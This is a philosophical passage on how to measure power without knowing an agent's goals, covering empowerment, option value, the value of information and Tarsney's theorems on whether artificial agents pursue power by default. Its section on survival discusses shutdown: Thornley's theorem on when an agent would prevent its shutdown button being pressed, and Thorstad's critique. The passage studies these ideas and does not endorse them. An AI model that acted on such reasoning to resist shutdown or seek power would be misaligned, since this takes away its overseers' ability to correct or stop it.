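Empowerment is easy to calculate when each action sequence has one definite result. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a later survey with the same main title, show that it then equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable observations the agent can reach. For example, suppose a robot on a large grid can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay put, and perceives only its own location. After one step it can be on any of five squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave it where it was, so its five actions have only three results and its empowerment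 falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. With walls on all four sides, every action has the same result and its empowerment is zero. Over two steps on the open grid, its 25 possible action sequences lead to only 13 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits.

An agent has less empowerment when chance affects what its actions do. Suppose an agent has two buttons, each meant to light a different lamp. If the right lamp always lights, the agent has one bit of empowerment. If the wrong lamp lights one time in ten, it has about 0.53 bits. If the lamps light at random regardless of which button it presses, it has none, even though it has two actions and two possible observations.

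Klyubin and colleagues also ran simulations showing how much empowerment depends on where an agent is. They gave a simulated agent a sensor with 16 possible readings, which indicated the rough direction of a signal source, and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the most empowering set of moves. Near the source, the best sets gave 4 bits of empowerment over four steps, equivalent to complete control over all 16 readings. Further out they gave 2.81 bits, equivalent to control over seven readings, because the agent could not travel far enough in four steps to change the direction of the source much.

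Relying on the senses deals with duplicates without mentioning goals, but sometimes gives odd results. If a donor sends money to a distant country and never learns what happened, her donation adds nothing to her empowerment, even though it was important. An animal that can produce a flash in the dark and see it has more empowerment than one that can't, even if the flash is useless. The measure also ignores how much an outcome matters. A judge who can only convict or acquit has one bit of empowerment, while someone choosing among 1,024 shades of paint that she can tell apart has ten.

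Salge and colleagues treat empowerment as a proxy for being prepared. They point out that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. They hypothesise, but have not established, that animals without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising their empowerment. They also warn that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out the state someone wants unless that state is highly empowered. For example, a robot following this rule would stay in the middle of a maze even if its goal were at the end of a blind alley.

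### Averages over goals, and an example

Another approach is to work out how well an agent could do at each goal from a given position, then average over the goals. Turner and colleagues measure power in roughly this way. Tarsney considers a simpler version, in which we find the highest probability the agent could give each event, meaning each set of outcomes, and average these probabilities. In effect, each event is an all-or-nothing goal, and all these goals get equal weight. This gives a complete ranking of positions, but the ranking is only as neutral as the equal weighting. Tarsney shows that no complete ranking can predict the choices of random agents under every goal distribution his assumptions allow.

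To compare the measures, suppose Nora's station sells three passes for a day when every train is running. The bay pass covers three neighbouring beaches, the town pass covers the museum and the cinema, and the museum pass covers only the museum. She can always stay at home. As before, she values the coast at 1, whichever beach she goes to, the museum at 0.6 and home at 0. She values the cinema at 0.3. In the second empowerment row, fog covers the bay, so she perceives the same thing on arrival at all three beaches.

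| Measure | Bay pass | Town pass | Museum pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best option by Nora's own utilities | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Number of options | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Inclusion | unranked against the other two | above the museum pass | below the town pass |
| Empowerment on a clear day | 2 bits | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| Empowerment in fog | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| Average over events, three separate beaches | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
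| Average over events, beaches merged into one outcome | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The town pass includes the museum pass, so it never does worse. The bay pass ranks first or ties for last, depending mainly on whether the three beaches count as three outcomes or one. A symmetric goal distribution doesn't settle how to count them, because both averages treat every outcome on their list alike and differ only in which outcomes are listed. Whether Nora can tell the beaches apart doesn't settle it in general either. If she only wants to swim, the beaches are interchangeable even when she can see which is which. If her sister is waiting on the north beach, they are different outcomes even when fog keeps her from telling them apart.

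So power can be defined without saying what the agent wants, if we leave the bay pass and the town pass unranked. Ranking them requires a view about which differences between outcomes matter, which is hard to form without assuming something about what agents might want.

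## Why would an agent value options it may never use?

Nora's rail pass covers the museum, but she will go there only if the coast train doesn't run, which has a one in five chance of happening. The museum would be worth 0.6 to her in that case, so including it adds 0.12 to the value of the pass. This is *option value*, the value of being able to choose later instead of committing now. Economists worked out the main ideas in the 1960s and 1970s while studying factories and valleys rather than power.

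### Waiting until one knows more

The economist Tjalling Koopmans wrote about this question in *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1964). In a discussion at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, he described a planner who gives up some satisfaction now to "leave open more doors in the future". Such a planner might buy machinery that can make many kinds of goods, even though specialised machinery would be more economical if the planner already knew which goods to make. Koopmans found the idea hard to formalise and said his own attempt had not gone far.

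Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied projects with uncertain environmental costs in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Fisher (1997) restated their model as a choice between preserving and developing a piece of land in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Suppose a government can dam a valley now or decide next year, and that nobody can undo a dam. From next year on, the dam would bring benefits worth 6. The intact valley would be worth 10 if a rare plant there yields a drug, and 0 if it doesn't. The two outcomes are equally likely, and botanists will know which is true by next year.

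If the government had to settle the valley's future today, it would compare 6 for the dam with an average of 5 for the valley, and it would build. If it waits, it can keep the valley when the plant is useful and build when it isn't, which is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8. The option value is the difference between 8 and 6. In general, with E standing for the average over what the government may learn:

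option value = E[max(dam, valley)] − max(E[dam], E[valley])

This value can't be negative, because choosing the best option in each case is at least as good on average as choosing one option for every case. It also doesn't require the government to dislike risk.

An agent has to weigh option value against what it loses by waiting. The government should still build now if the dam would bring over 2 more this year than the valley would. Fisher also points out that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime. If the botanists were never going to find out about the plant, waiting would be worth 6, the same as deciding today. The OECD likewise lists a chance to learn, along with uncertainty and irreversibility, among the conditions for this kind of option value.

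### Not knowing what one will want

The government in this example knows what it cares about and is unsure only about the facts. People can also be unsure about their future tastes. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered someone who first chooses a menu and later picks one item from it. He allowed two menus combined to be strictly better than either alone, which can't happen for a person certain of their tastes and circumstances.

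Suppose all the trains are running, but Nora doesn't know on Friday how she will feel on Saturday. She is equally likely to wake up energetic or tired. If she is energetic, the coast is worth 1 to her and the museum 0.4. If she is tired, the coast is worth 0.2 and the museum 0.8. A ticket to either place alone is worth 0.6 on average. A pass for both lets her choose on Saturday, so it is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.9.

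Kreps's formula for the value of a menu *M* is

V(*M*) = Σₛ max u(*x*, *s*)

where *s* is a possible future taste, u(*x*, *s*) is the value of item *x* under that taste, and the maximum is over the items on the menu. A menu is worth the sum, over possible future tastes, of its best item under each taste. The numbers u(*x*, *s*) already include the probability of each taste, so Nora's energetic mood contributes 0.5 to the value of the pass and her tired mood contributes 0.4.

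Kreps proved that when the number of items is finite, a complete and consistent ranking of menus fits this formula exactly when it meets two conditions. First, a menu must be at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. Second, if adding some items to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains it must not improve the larger menu either. These conditions allow a red car to add nothing to a menu that already includes a blue one. Pattanaik and Xu's axioms rule this out because they imply that every new option adds freedom.

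Someone's choices between menus don't reveal everything in the formula. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that representations of this kind don't separate tastes from beliefs about how likely those tastes are. A rare mood in which the destination matters a great deal can affect Nora's ranking in the same way as a common mood in which it matters little. Ahn and Sarver show how to separate the two by also using what people later pick from the menus. These later choices can also reveal tastes that a person completely failed to foresee. Someone who overlooks a taste will undervalue the options that would satisfy it.

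### Whose uncertainty is it?

The friend who buys Nora a pass without knowing what she likes can use the same formula, with each *s* standing for a goal that Nora may already have. Tarsney values a decision tree by the best lottery available in it. Averaging that value over the goals an agent might have gives a sum like Kreps's.

A special case shows how much an extra option is worth on average. Suppose Nora's utility for each of *n* destinations is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and knowing some of these utilities would not help the friend predict the rest. The probability that all *n* utilities are below *x*, for *x* between 0 and 1, is *xⁿ*. The average of the highest utility is the area under 1 − *xⁿ* between 0 and 1, which is *n*/(*n* + 1). One more option raises this average by 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)).

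| Number of options | Average value of the best one | Gain from one more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

The gain from each extra option shrinks quickly here because no destination can be worth more than 1. It shrinks more slowly if very high utilities are possible but rare. With an exponential distribution, the tenth option still adds a tenth of what a single option is worth on average. The gain shrinks faster if the options are similar; for example, a fourth beach would add little to three.

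The figure of 0.91 for ten options describes the friend's uncertainty. If Nora knows that she wants to go to the coast and that the train will run, the other nine destinations on her pass are worth nothing to her, and a ticket to the coast would do just as well. The friend should still buy the pass, because a ticket picked at random would be the wrong one nine times out of ten.

We could find out which situation Nora is in by offering her a cup of coffee in exchange for the other nine destinations. If she is certain of her tastes and of the trains, she should accept, since she gives up nothing she would use. If she is unsure of either, she should refuse unless she values the coffee more than being able to go somewhere else.

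Much of the disagreement about power depends on this difference. A long menu probably contains something good whatever the agent's goal is, which supports the value claim. But the agent may still see no value in keeping its options open. An agent that is certain of everything will prefer the longer menu if its favourite option is only on that one, and will then take that option and lose interest in the rest. Only an agent that is itself uncertain has a reason to give something up to keep the other options.

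Most agents with long plans face some uncertainty, even if their final goal is fixed. A machine that wants only paperclips may not know whether steel or aluminium will be cheaper next year, so it has a reason to prefer money to a warehouse full of steel, even if the steel is worth the same amount today. If it knew it would need exactly that much steel, the money would have no such advantage.

### Free information

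Nora would lose nothing by reading a free service bulletin before picking a platform. The statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that, in general, making a free observation before choosing is never worse in expected utility than choosing at once, and is better if there is any chance that the result will change the choice. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in unpublished notes in the 1920s, as Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge*. *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) traces another early version to a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

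In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem with a bet that wins or loses a dollar on a horse called Red Rum. Suppose the horse has an even chance of winning, so the bet is worth nothing on average. A tipster gives free predictions, and half the time he predicts a win. The horse wins 70 per cent of the races he says it will win and 30 per cent of the others. Someone who bets only when he predicts a win can expect to gain ½ × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.20 dollars. If the tips were too unreliable to affect the decision, listening to them would not change the expected winnings.

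The proof uses the inequality from the example of the dam. Ahmed and Salow illustrate it with a government that wants to maximise its citizens' total income after tax. The government could impose one tax scheme on the whole country, or give each state whichever available scheme is best for that state. The total can't be lower if each state gets its best scheme. In the theorem, the possible observations correspond to the states, and looking first lets the agent choose the best act for each observation.

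The extra plans are valuable here because the agent itself is uncertain. An agent that already knew the result of the race would have no use for the tip, no matter how little other people knew about its goals. The proof doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so the theorem is good evidence that information is useful for almost any goal.

The argument needs some assumptions. One is that making the observation doesn't affect the things the choice depends on. Skyrms illustrates this with a film scene in which Costello has to keep a match dry until the crucial moment, but lights it beforehand to make sure it is dry, which uses it up. The agent must also expect to draw the right conclusion from what it sees and then choose the best act. A compulsive loser, who learns the truth and then picks the worst act available, would do better not to look.

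Ahmed and Salow think the theorem can fail even for someone who reasons well. They imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance shows the direction only to within one step on either side. You can bet on an odd number or an even number, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. If the hand is at 53, you know after a glance only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you buy the bet on an even number and lose. If the hand is at an even number, you buy the bet on an odd number and lose too. If you didn't look, you would buy neither bet, because each would have only a 50% chance of winning.

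This example works only if you can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is. If you knew that your evidence was "52, 53 or 54", you could work out that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow accept that philosophers dispute whether this is possible, but argue that a supposed platitude shouldn't depend on the answer. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds another exception, for agents whose beliefs are too imprecise to be represented by exact probabilities. Free information therefore isn't guaranteed to help, but these cases give little reason to doubt that it usually does.

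### Options that make an agent worse off

A single harmful option refutes the principle in Kreps's first condition, that a longer menu is never worse. The value claim concerns only most final goals, so only a situation in which more options would harm almost anyone counts against it.

In *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982), Gerald Dworkin gave several reasons to doubt the principle, one of which is that choosing takes time and effort. Suppose Nora's utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 as before, and the effort of finding out how much she would like a destination lowers her utility by 0.02. If she had to look into thirty destinations, she could expect 30/31 − 0.60, or about 0.37, compared with 0.48 if she had only one. But she is free to look into any six and ignore the rest, in which case she can expect 6/7 − 0.12, or about 0.74. The effort of deliberating therefore reduces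 the benefit of a long menu, but the menu harms only someone who can't easily ignore most of it.

Ignoring an option does less to avoid the social pressure that Dworkin describes. Once people have a choice, others can hold them responsible for what they choose and press them to choose differently. Suppose a firm that has always closed in August now lets its staff work through the month. An employee can still go on holiday, but her colleagues may now think she is lazy. If other people's opinions count as part of the outcome, the new option has removed the outcome she liked best, a holiday that nobody could hold against her. Despite this drawback, the option may be worth having for someone who badly needs the August wages.

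In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described a different kind of case, in which an agent does better by giving up an option it could have kept without effort or expense. Suppose an army holds a town with a bridge behind it. Being left in peace is worth 10 to the army, retreating under attack 4, and fighting to the end 1. The enemy will attack only if it expects the army to retreat. With the bridge standing, the army would rather retreat than fight, so the enemy attacks and the army gets 4. If the army burns the bridge and the enemy sees it burning, the enemy expects a fight and doesn't attack, so the army gets 10.

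This refutes the principle that having more options is never worse, and the army would do better without the bridge whatever it wanted the town for. The value claim therefore fails in this situation if power is the number of acts available. It holds up better if power is the range of outcomes an agent can bring about. The army can bring about peace only without the bridge, so burning it removes an act but adds an achievable outcome. The value claim also has to be restricted to most situations, not only to most goals, as Bostrom's definition already was.

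Temptation can make an option harmful without any enemy. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), gave each item on a menu two numbers, u for how good it is in the agent's considered view and v for how tempting it is. The menu is worth

max(u + v) − max(v)

where each maximum is over the items on the menu. Suppose a man on a diet gives fruit a u of 6 and a v of 0, and cake a u of 3 and a v of 2. A menu with only fruit is worth 6. If cake is also available, he still eats the fruit, but the menu is worth only 6 − 2 = 4, because resisting the cake takes effort. If the cake's v is 4, he eats it and the menu is worth 7 − 4 = 3. He would do better in both cases if there were no cake.

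In Kreps's formula, every possible taste adds to a menu's value, but here the tempting taste subtracts from it. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's model so that an agent can want flexibility in some contingencies and commitment in others. For example, the same person may want a long wine list and no cigarettes in the house.

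The economist Robert Sugden gave commitment less weight and proposed judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people. *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) objects that this assumes people who are unsure of their future preferences reject any kind of self-constraint, and that the assumption lacks psychological substance. People who distrust the tastes they may have later do sometimes limit their own choices, as Zeke wanted to do when he welcomed a compulsion to worship Baal. Temptation is thus another exception to Kreps's first condition, but it affects only agents that expect to want things they now think they shouldn't choose. An agent whose goal never changes and who has no trouble acting on it isn't harmed by having a tempting option like cake.

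### Paying not to know

Gallow gives an example in which an agent gives up paperclips to avoid information, although its goal never changes and it is always rational by its own standards. Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent, wants only paperclips. At stage 1 she can hand over 90 paperclips or none, and at stage 2 she can hand over one or none. Yesterday someone analysed her program and predicted, with perfect accuracy, what she would do at stage 2. If the prediction was that she would hand over one, she has already received 100. She will learn what the prediction was unless she hands over the 90 paperclips at stage 1.

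Sia follows evidential decision theory, so she chooses the act she would be most glad to learn she had chosen. If she reaches stage 2 without knowing the prediction, she gives up one paperclip, because doing so is evidence that she has received 100. If she knows the prediction, giving up the paperclip is no new evidence about the 100, so she keeps it. But the predictor will have foreseen this, so she will have received nothing.

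| At stage 1 | At stage 2 | Final total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pays 90 and doesn't learn the prediction | Pays 1 | 9 |
| Pays nothing and learns the prediction | Pays nothing | 0 |
| Pays nothing and learns the prediction | Pays 1 | 99 |

How Sia should choose at stage 1 depends on how a rational agent plans ahead. A *sophisticated* chooser works out what she would do at stage 2 and takes that as given when she decides at stage 1. Sia would like to end up with 99 paperclips, but she knows that she won't give one up once she learns the prediction. She therefore expects 0 if she keeps her 90 paperclips and 9 if she gives them up, so she gives them up to avoid learning the prediction. A *resolute* chooser picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it, even when a later step no longer maximises expected utility. She keeps her 90 paperclips, learns the prediction, gives up one anyway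 and ends up with 99.

Skyrms had already observed that Good's theorem fails in evidential decision theory. He used a similar problem, in which someone turns down a free look into a box before deciding whether to take that box alone or both that box and a second one. Gallow adds that he could have made the same points about planning with a causal decision theorist, who chooses acts based on what they would bring about.

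Each way of planning has an awkward consequence. The sophisticated chooser gets 90 fewer paperclips than the resolute one, while the resolute chooser gives away a paperclip at stage 2 even though she can see that it will gain her nothing. On the resolute view, she should do this only because of her earlier plan. An agent who started at stage 2 with the same knowledge but no earlier choice should keep the paperclip. Gallow describes both views without choosing between them, and notes that the sophisticated view is orthodox.

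The example counts against the usefulness of free information only if Sia is a sophisticated chooser who can't commit herself in advance. With the information, she still has the same two acts at stage 2, and if she carried out a plan to pay regardless, she would get a value of 99. The information harms her because she won't carry out that plan. The man on a diet who knows he will eat the cake is in a similar position, as is the army that would retreat if attacked.

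Ulysses solved a similar problem by having his crew tie him to the mast, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Gallow points out that if Sia can bind herself in this way, she will behave exactly like a resolute chooser. Self-binding is therefore an unusual kind of power, an option worth having because it can remove other options.

The two ways of planning lead Nora to the same choice. Her goal stays the same, and the chance that the coast train runs doesn't depend on what anyone expects her to do, so a plan that is best on Friday is still best on Saturday. Tarsney uses decision trees of this kind, in which the agent has one utility function throughout and every chance event has a fixed probability. In such trees, an additional option can't make the agent worse off by its own standards, because the agent can ignore it.

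## What can be proved about power when the agent's goal is unknown?

A friend who knows nothing about Nora's tastes should buy her the rail pass, because it is better than the ticket under some rankings of the destinations and worse under none. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney extends this reasoning to any finite number of choices and chance events. He asks when an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goal can tell which of two positions the agent is more likely to choose. Earlier theorems about power mostly assumed that the agent collects rewards along the way, or that its surroundings have a particular structure. Tarsney assumes much less about both. He states four positive results, two of which need a small repair, and one negative result.

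### The setting

An agent faces a finite decision tree that ends in one of at least three outcomes. A position is any point in the tree together with everything that can still follow from it. At each position the agent can choose among plans, some of which may involve tossing a coin. Each plan gives a lottery over the outcomes. The agent assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and maximises expected utility. The agent is certain that its utilities will stay the same and that it will keep maximising expected utility.

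These assumptions exclude the man on a diet and Sia's trouble with the predictor. The agent values a position by the best lottery available there, regardless of how it arrived or what else it could have chosen. An instrumental goal then appears as a tendency to choose one kind of position over another.

With three outcomes, we can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for getting one outcome for certain, and the centre stands for equal chances of all three. A utility function gives a direction across the triangle in which lotteries get better, and lotteries of equal value lie on parallel lines. Because the agent can toss coins, it can mix any two lotteries available to it, so the region it can choose from has no holes or dents.

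### What it means to know nothing about a goal

Tarsney puts three conditions on the goal distribution.

The probability distribution over the agent's possible goals must be *symmetric*, meaning that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of it. An observer who knows nothing about Nora has no reason to expect her to favour one destination over another.

An ignorant observer's probability distribution over possible utility functions must be *regular*, which means that it rules out no region of them. With three outcomes, every utility function is a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1, and any part of the cube with positive volume must have positive probability. For example, the observer can't rule out that Nora values all three destinations at between 0.7 and 0.8.

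It must also be *almost surely non-uniform*, meaning there is zero probability that every outcome has the same utility. This condition has less to do with ignorance than with Tarsney's aim of making predictions about agents, since something indifferent between all outcomes has in effect no final goal.

He deliberately assumes nothing more, so the utilities need not be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the utility of one outcome may carry information about the utility of another. The conditions treat the outcomes alike but barely constrain the pattern of an agent's utilities. They permit a distribution under which the agent almost certainly loves a single outcome and cares little about the rest, and another under which it almost certainly hates a single outcome and is happy with any of the others. A positive result has to hold under both, which makes it stronger but harder to obtain.

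### Three grades of convergence

Suppose a random agent must choose between two positions, and some ranking places one above the other. Tarsney calls the ranking

- *weakly convergent* if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one,
- *strictly convergent* if it is always more likely to choose the higher one,
- *absolutely convergent* if it always chooses the higher one with probability 1.

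"Always" here means for every pair that the ranking orders and every goal distribution that meets the three conditions. Strict convergence comes closest to the ordinary idea that most goals favour something, but it doesn't specify how large that majority is.

He then tests four ways of ranking positions by power:

| Relation | When position X has more power than position Y | Tarsney's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
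| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | strict |
| Interiority | X offers every lottery that Y offers, with room to spare in every direction | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | X offers a relabelled copy of what Y offers, and more | weak only |
| Permuted interiority | X offers a relabelled copy of what Y offers, with room to spare in every direction | strict |

### More of the same, and more in every direction

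By Proposition 1, inclusion is strictly convergent. Half of the proof is that no agent prefers the smaller position, because the larger position also offers the agent's best lottery from the smaller one.

The other half shows that some agents strictly prefer the larger position. Any lottery that only the larger position offers lies outside the smaller region, and because that region is convex, a straight line can separate it from the lottery. An agent whose utilities increase across that line, towards the lottery, prefers the lottery to anything in the smaller position. Agents with slightly different utilities do too, so these utility functions fill a whole region, which has positive probability under the regularity condition. Since all other agents are indifferent and toss a coin, the larger position is more likely to be chosen.

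The larger offer may be only slightly more likely to be chosen. Suppose one offer lets Nora choose the coast or the museum for certain, and a larger offer adds a mystery ticket that leads to the coast or the museum with probability 49.5 per cent each, and home with probability 1 per cent. The ticket appeals only to someone who would most like to be at home and values the coast and the museum almost equally. If the three utilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, fewer than one agent in a hundred wants the ticket, and a random agent has about a 50.3 per cent chance of choosing the larger offer. Proposition 1 covers both this case and the rail pass, which attracts a much larger majority.

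Proposition 2 concerns interiority, the more demanding relation. Suppose a clerk draws Nora's destination from a hat, giving her a one in three chance of each. Members of a railway club may rig the draw however they like, provided each destination keeps a chance of at least 20 per cent. A member can therefore give her favourite destination a chance of up to 60 per cent. Members can also choose the fair draw or any small departure from it.

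With her usual utilities, Nora gets 0.53 from the fair draw and 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 as a member. Everyone else who has any preference between the destinations also gains. In general, an agent can start from the best lottery in the smaller position and shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. The larger position includes all lotteries close enough to the original, so the new lottery is still available there. This fails only for an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, which has probability zero.

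The result also implies that any agent with a preference would accept some risk to join the club. Suppose joining carries a risk of being sent to the worst of the three destinations. Someone who cares only about reaching her favourite would accept a risk of up to 44 per cent, since membership raises her chance from 33 per cent to 60. Someone who cares only about avoiding the worst would accept up to about 17 per cent. Everyone else is in between, so an observer can predict that any agent with a preference would accept a risk of 15 per cent. Under inclusion alone, some agents would accept no risk.

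Interiority rarely holds, though, because no set of lotteries can surround a lottery on an edge of the triangle, where some outcome has no chance of happening. Nora's ordinary ticket lets her stay at home for certain, which is one such lottery, so no pass is superior to the ticket in this sense. This is the right result, because someone who most wants to stay at home gains nothing from any pass.

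### What survival, information and resources have to be like

Tarsney uses these two relations to support older claims about convergent goals, and he is open about the idealisation this takes.

For survival, he supposes that a living agent could get whatever would have happened after its death by doing nothing. This requires that outcomes not include whether the agent is alive. Regan's Joan, for example, wants to be dead, and she cannot get that by staying alive and doing nothing. The assumption also requires that other people treat an idle agent as they would treat a dead one, which an heir or a rival might not do.

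Tarsney adds that survival will typically be superior by interiority as well, except where the lottery that results from the agent's death lies on the boundary of what it could achieve alive. This exception may be common. If an architect has told nobody her plans for a cathedral, her death ensures that it will never be built, which puts the resulting lottery on the boundary. If she wanted only that the cathedral never be built, she would gain nothing by living.

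In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) extends the point of his bank robbery example to survival, which may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them together. This doesn't refute Proposition 1, but it makes the idealisation harder to accept. If engineers ask a machine to switch itself off and the machine cares about doing as they ask, staying on and doing nothing is still a refusal, so it can get the result of complying only by switching off.

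A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad describes, makes a similar assumption explicit. In the theorem, an agent can prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone, or try to press it. Thornley assumes that the agent cares only about the lotteries that result, not about what it did to the button, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that minds tampering with buttons. Given this and five other, more familiar assumptions, the agent reliably prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and tries to press it if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed.

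Showing that information is useful requires milder assumptions. With the service bulletin, Nora can go to the coast if the train is running and to the museum if not. She can also go to the museum if the coast train is running and, if it isn't, wait for it and end up at home, which would suit someone who likes home best and the coast least. If she ignores the bulletin, she faces the same lotteries as before.

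This last step requires that the bulletin is free to read and that reading it doesn't change what her acts lead to on average. If the railway charged more to passengers who had read it, she couldn't get the old lotteries back. Under these assumptions, the information gives her at least as much power by inclusion as she had without it, a result close to Good's theorem. It need not give her more by interiority, because someone who most wants to visit the museum would go there with or without the bulletin.

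For resources, the answer depends largely on which relation we mean. If the agent can throw a resource away at no cost, having it can't reduce the lotteries available, so having it is at least as good for any goal. Interiority is stricter, because it requires the resource to help with every goal. Membership of the railway club meets that requirement only because of the rules of the imaginary draw. Money helps Nora reach the coast or the museum, but it adds little to her chance of spending Saturday at home.

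### When different outcomes count alike

An excursion that goes only to the coast can't be compared by inclusion with a free choice between the museum and home, since each offers something the other lacks. Yet the free choice seems to give more power. Tarsney suggests that power shouldn't depend on which outcomes an agent can bring about. Swapping "coast" and "museum" in the description of the excursion turns it into a trip to the museum, which the free choice includes, so the free choice has more power by permuted inclusion. Under a symmetric distribution, and ignoring ties, a random agent chooses it whenever the coast is not its favourite outcome, which happens two times out of three.

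According to Proposition 3, permuted inclusion is weakly but not strictly convergent. The argument for weak convergence is that, by symmetry, a random agent is as likely to prefer a position to its relabelled copy as the reverse, and adding lotteries to the copy cannot make it less attractive.

To show that strict convergence fails, Tarsney compares one fixed lottery with a choice between two others:

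| | Coast | Museum | Home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed lottery | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Choice, option 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Choice, option 2 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping the coast and the museum turns the fixed lottery into option 1, so the choice has more power by permuted inclusion. But every lottery gives home the same probability and differs only in how it divides the rest between the coast and the museum. People who prefer the coast therefore take the fixed lottery, and those who prefer the museum take the choice. The two preferences are equally likely, so people are no more likely to take the choice than the fixed lottery, despite its greater power, because option 2 benefits only those who would have taken option 1 anyway.

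The argument for weak convergence has a gap, however. It works when the relabelling swaps outcomes in pairs, because repeating a swap restores the original. It can fail when three outcomes change places in a circle. Start with the fixed lottery, call it A, and move each probability one place to the right, with the last going round to the front:

| | Coast | Museum | Home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
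| A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| B | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

B is a relabelled copy of A, so by permuted inclusion they give the agent equal power, and Proposition 3 implies that a random agent is equally likely to choose either. But under a symmetric distribution where the agent almost certainly wants one outcome and hardly cares about the other two, it chooses A if it wants the coast and B if it wants the museum or home. It therefore chooses B about two times out of three, so Proposition 3 is false as stated.

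Allowing only relabellings that swap outcomes in pairs repairs Tarsney's argument. The theorem of Turner and colleagues has this restriction, as Thorstad explains. Tarsney's counterexample to strict convergence still works because it uses only a swap.

Proposition 4, that permuted interiority is strictly convergent, needs the same repair. Permuted interiority requires the relabelled copy to fit inside the larger position with room to spare. Suppose Nora can choose between a flexible position, which offers any lottery with at least a 50 per cent chance of the coast, and a fixed lottery with an 80 per cent chance of the museum and 10 per cent each for the coast and home. Swapping the coast and the museum turns the fixed lottery into one with an 80 per cent chance of the coast, which lies well inside the flexible position. People who care only about the coast, or only about home, take the flexible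 position. Someone who cares only about the museum still takes the fixed lottery, because it gives her an 80 per cent chance instead of at most 50, so the relation isn't absolutely convergent. Tarsney's own example for this point uses two certain outcomes and their mixtures, a set that has no interior, but his conclusion is right.

To prove strict convergence, we compare the smaller position with its copy inside the larger one. A random agent is equally likely to prefer either, and some agents value the two equally. Because the larger position has options outside the copy, it offers these indifferent agents something better than either. By continuity, some agents who slightly prefer the smaller position to its copy will also choose the larger position, so a random agent is more likely to choose the larger position than the smaller one.

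This is also where Tarsney needs at least three outcomes. With two, the only agents on the borderline may be those who don't care which outcome they get. Suppose the smaller position gives Nora a 60 per cent chance of the coast and a 40 per cent chance of home, while the larger one lets her choose any chance of the coast between 30 and 50 per cent, with home otherwise. Swapping the outcomes turns the smaller position's 60 per cent chance of the coast into 40 per cent, which is inside the larger one's range. But everyone who prefers the coast takes the smaller position and everyone who prefers home takes the larger, so neither position is more likely to be chosen.

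### Why no ranking by power can be complete

All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked, and a better definition would not fix this. Proposition 5 shows that no ranking that compares every pair of positions can be weakly convergent while its strict part is strictly convergent.

Suppose there are four possible outcomes: the coast, the museum, the cinema and home. With a *veto*, Nora can remove any one of them, and the other three then have a chance of 1/3 each. With a *boost*, she can raise the chance of any one to 1/2, and the other three then have a chance of 1/6 each.

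| Utilities for coast, museum, cinema, home | Veto | Boost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 (dislikes one outcome) | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (likes one outcome) | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0 (Nora) | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 1, 0.6, 0.5, 0 (Nora, if she liked the cinema more) | 0.70 | 0.68 |

An agent that dislikes one outcome prefers the veto, and an agent that likes only one prefers the boost, whichever outcome it is. A symmetric distribution can give nearly all its probability to utilities very close to either pattern and still be regular, if it spreads the rest over all other utilities. A random agent then almost certainly chooses the veto under one such distribution and the boost under the other. A complete ranking must place the veto above, below or level with the boost, and each placement is wrong for at least one permitted distribution.

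The same construction works for any number of outcomes *n* ≥ 3. The veto leaves each remaining outcome a chance of 1/(*n* − 1), while the boost raises one outcome's chance to 3/(*n* + 2) and leaves each of the others 1/(*n* + 2).

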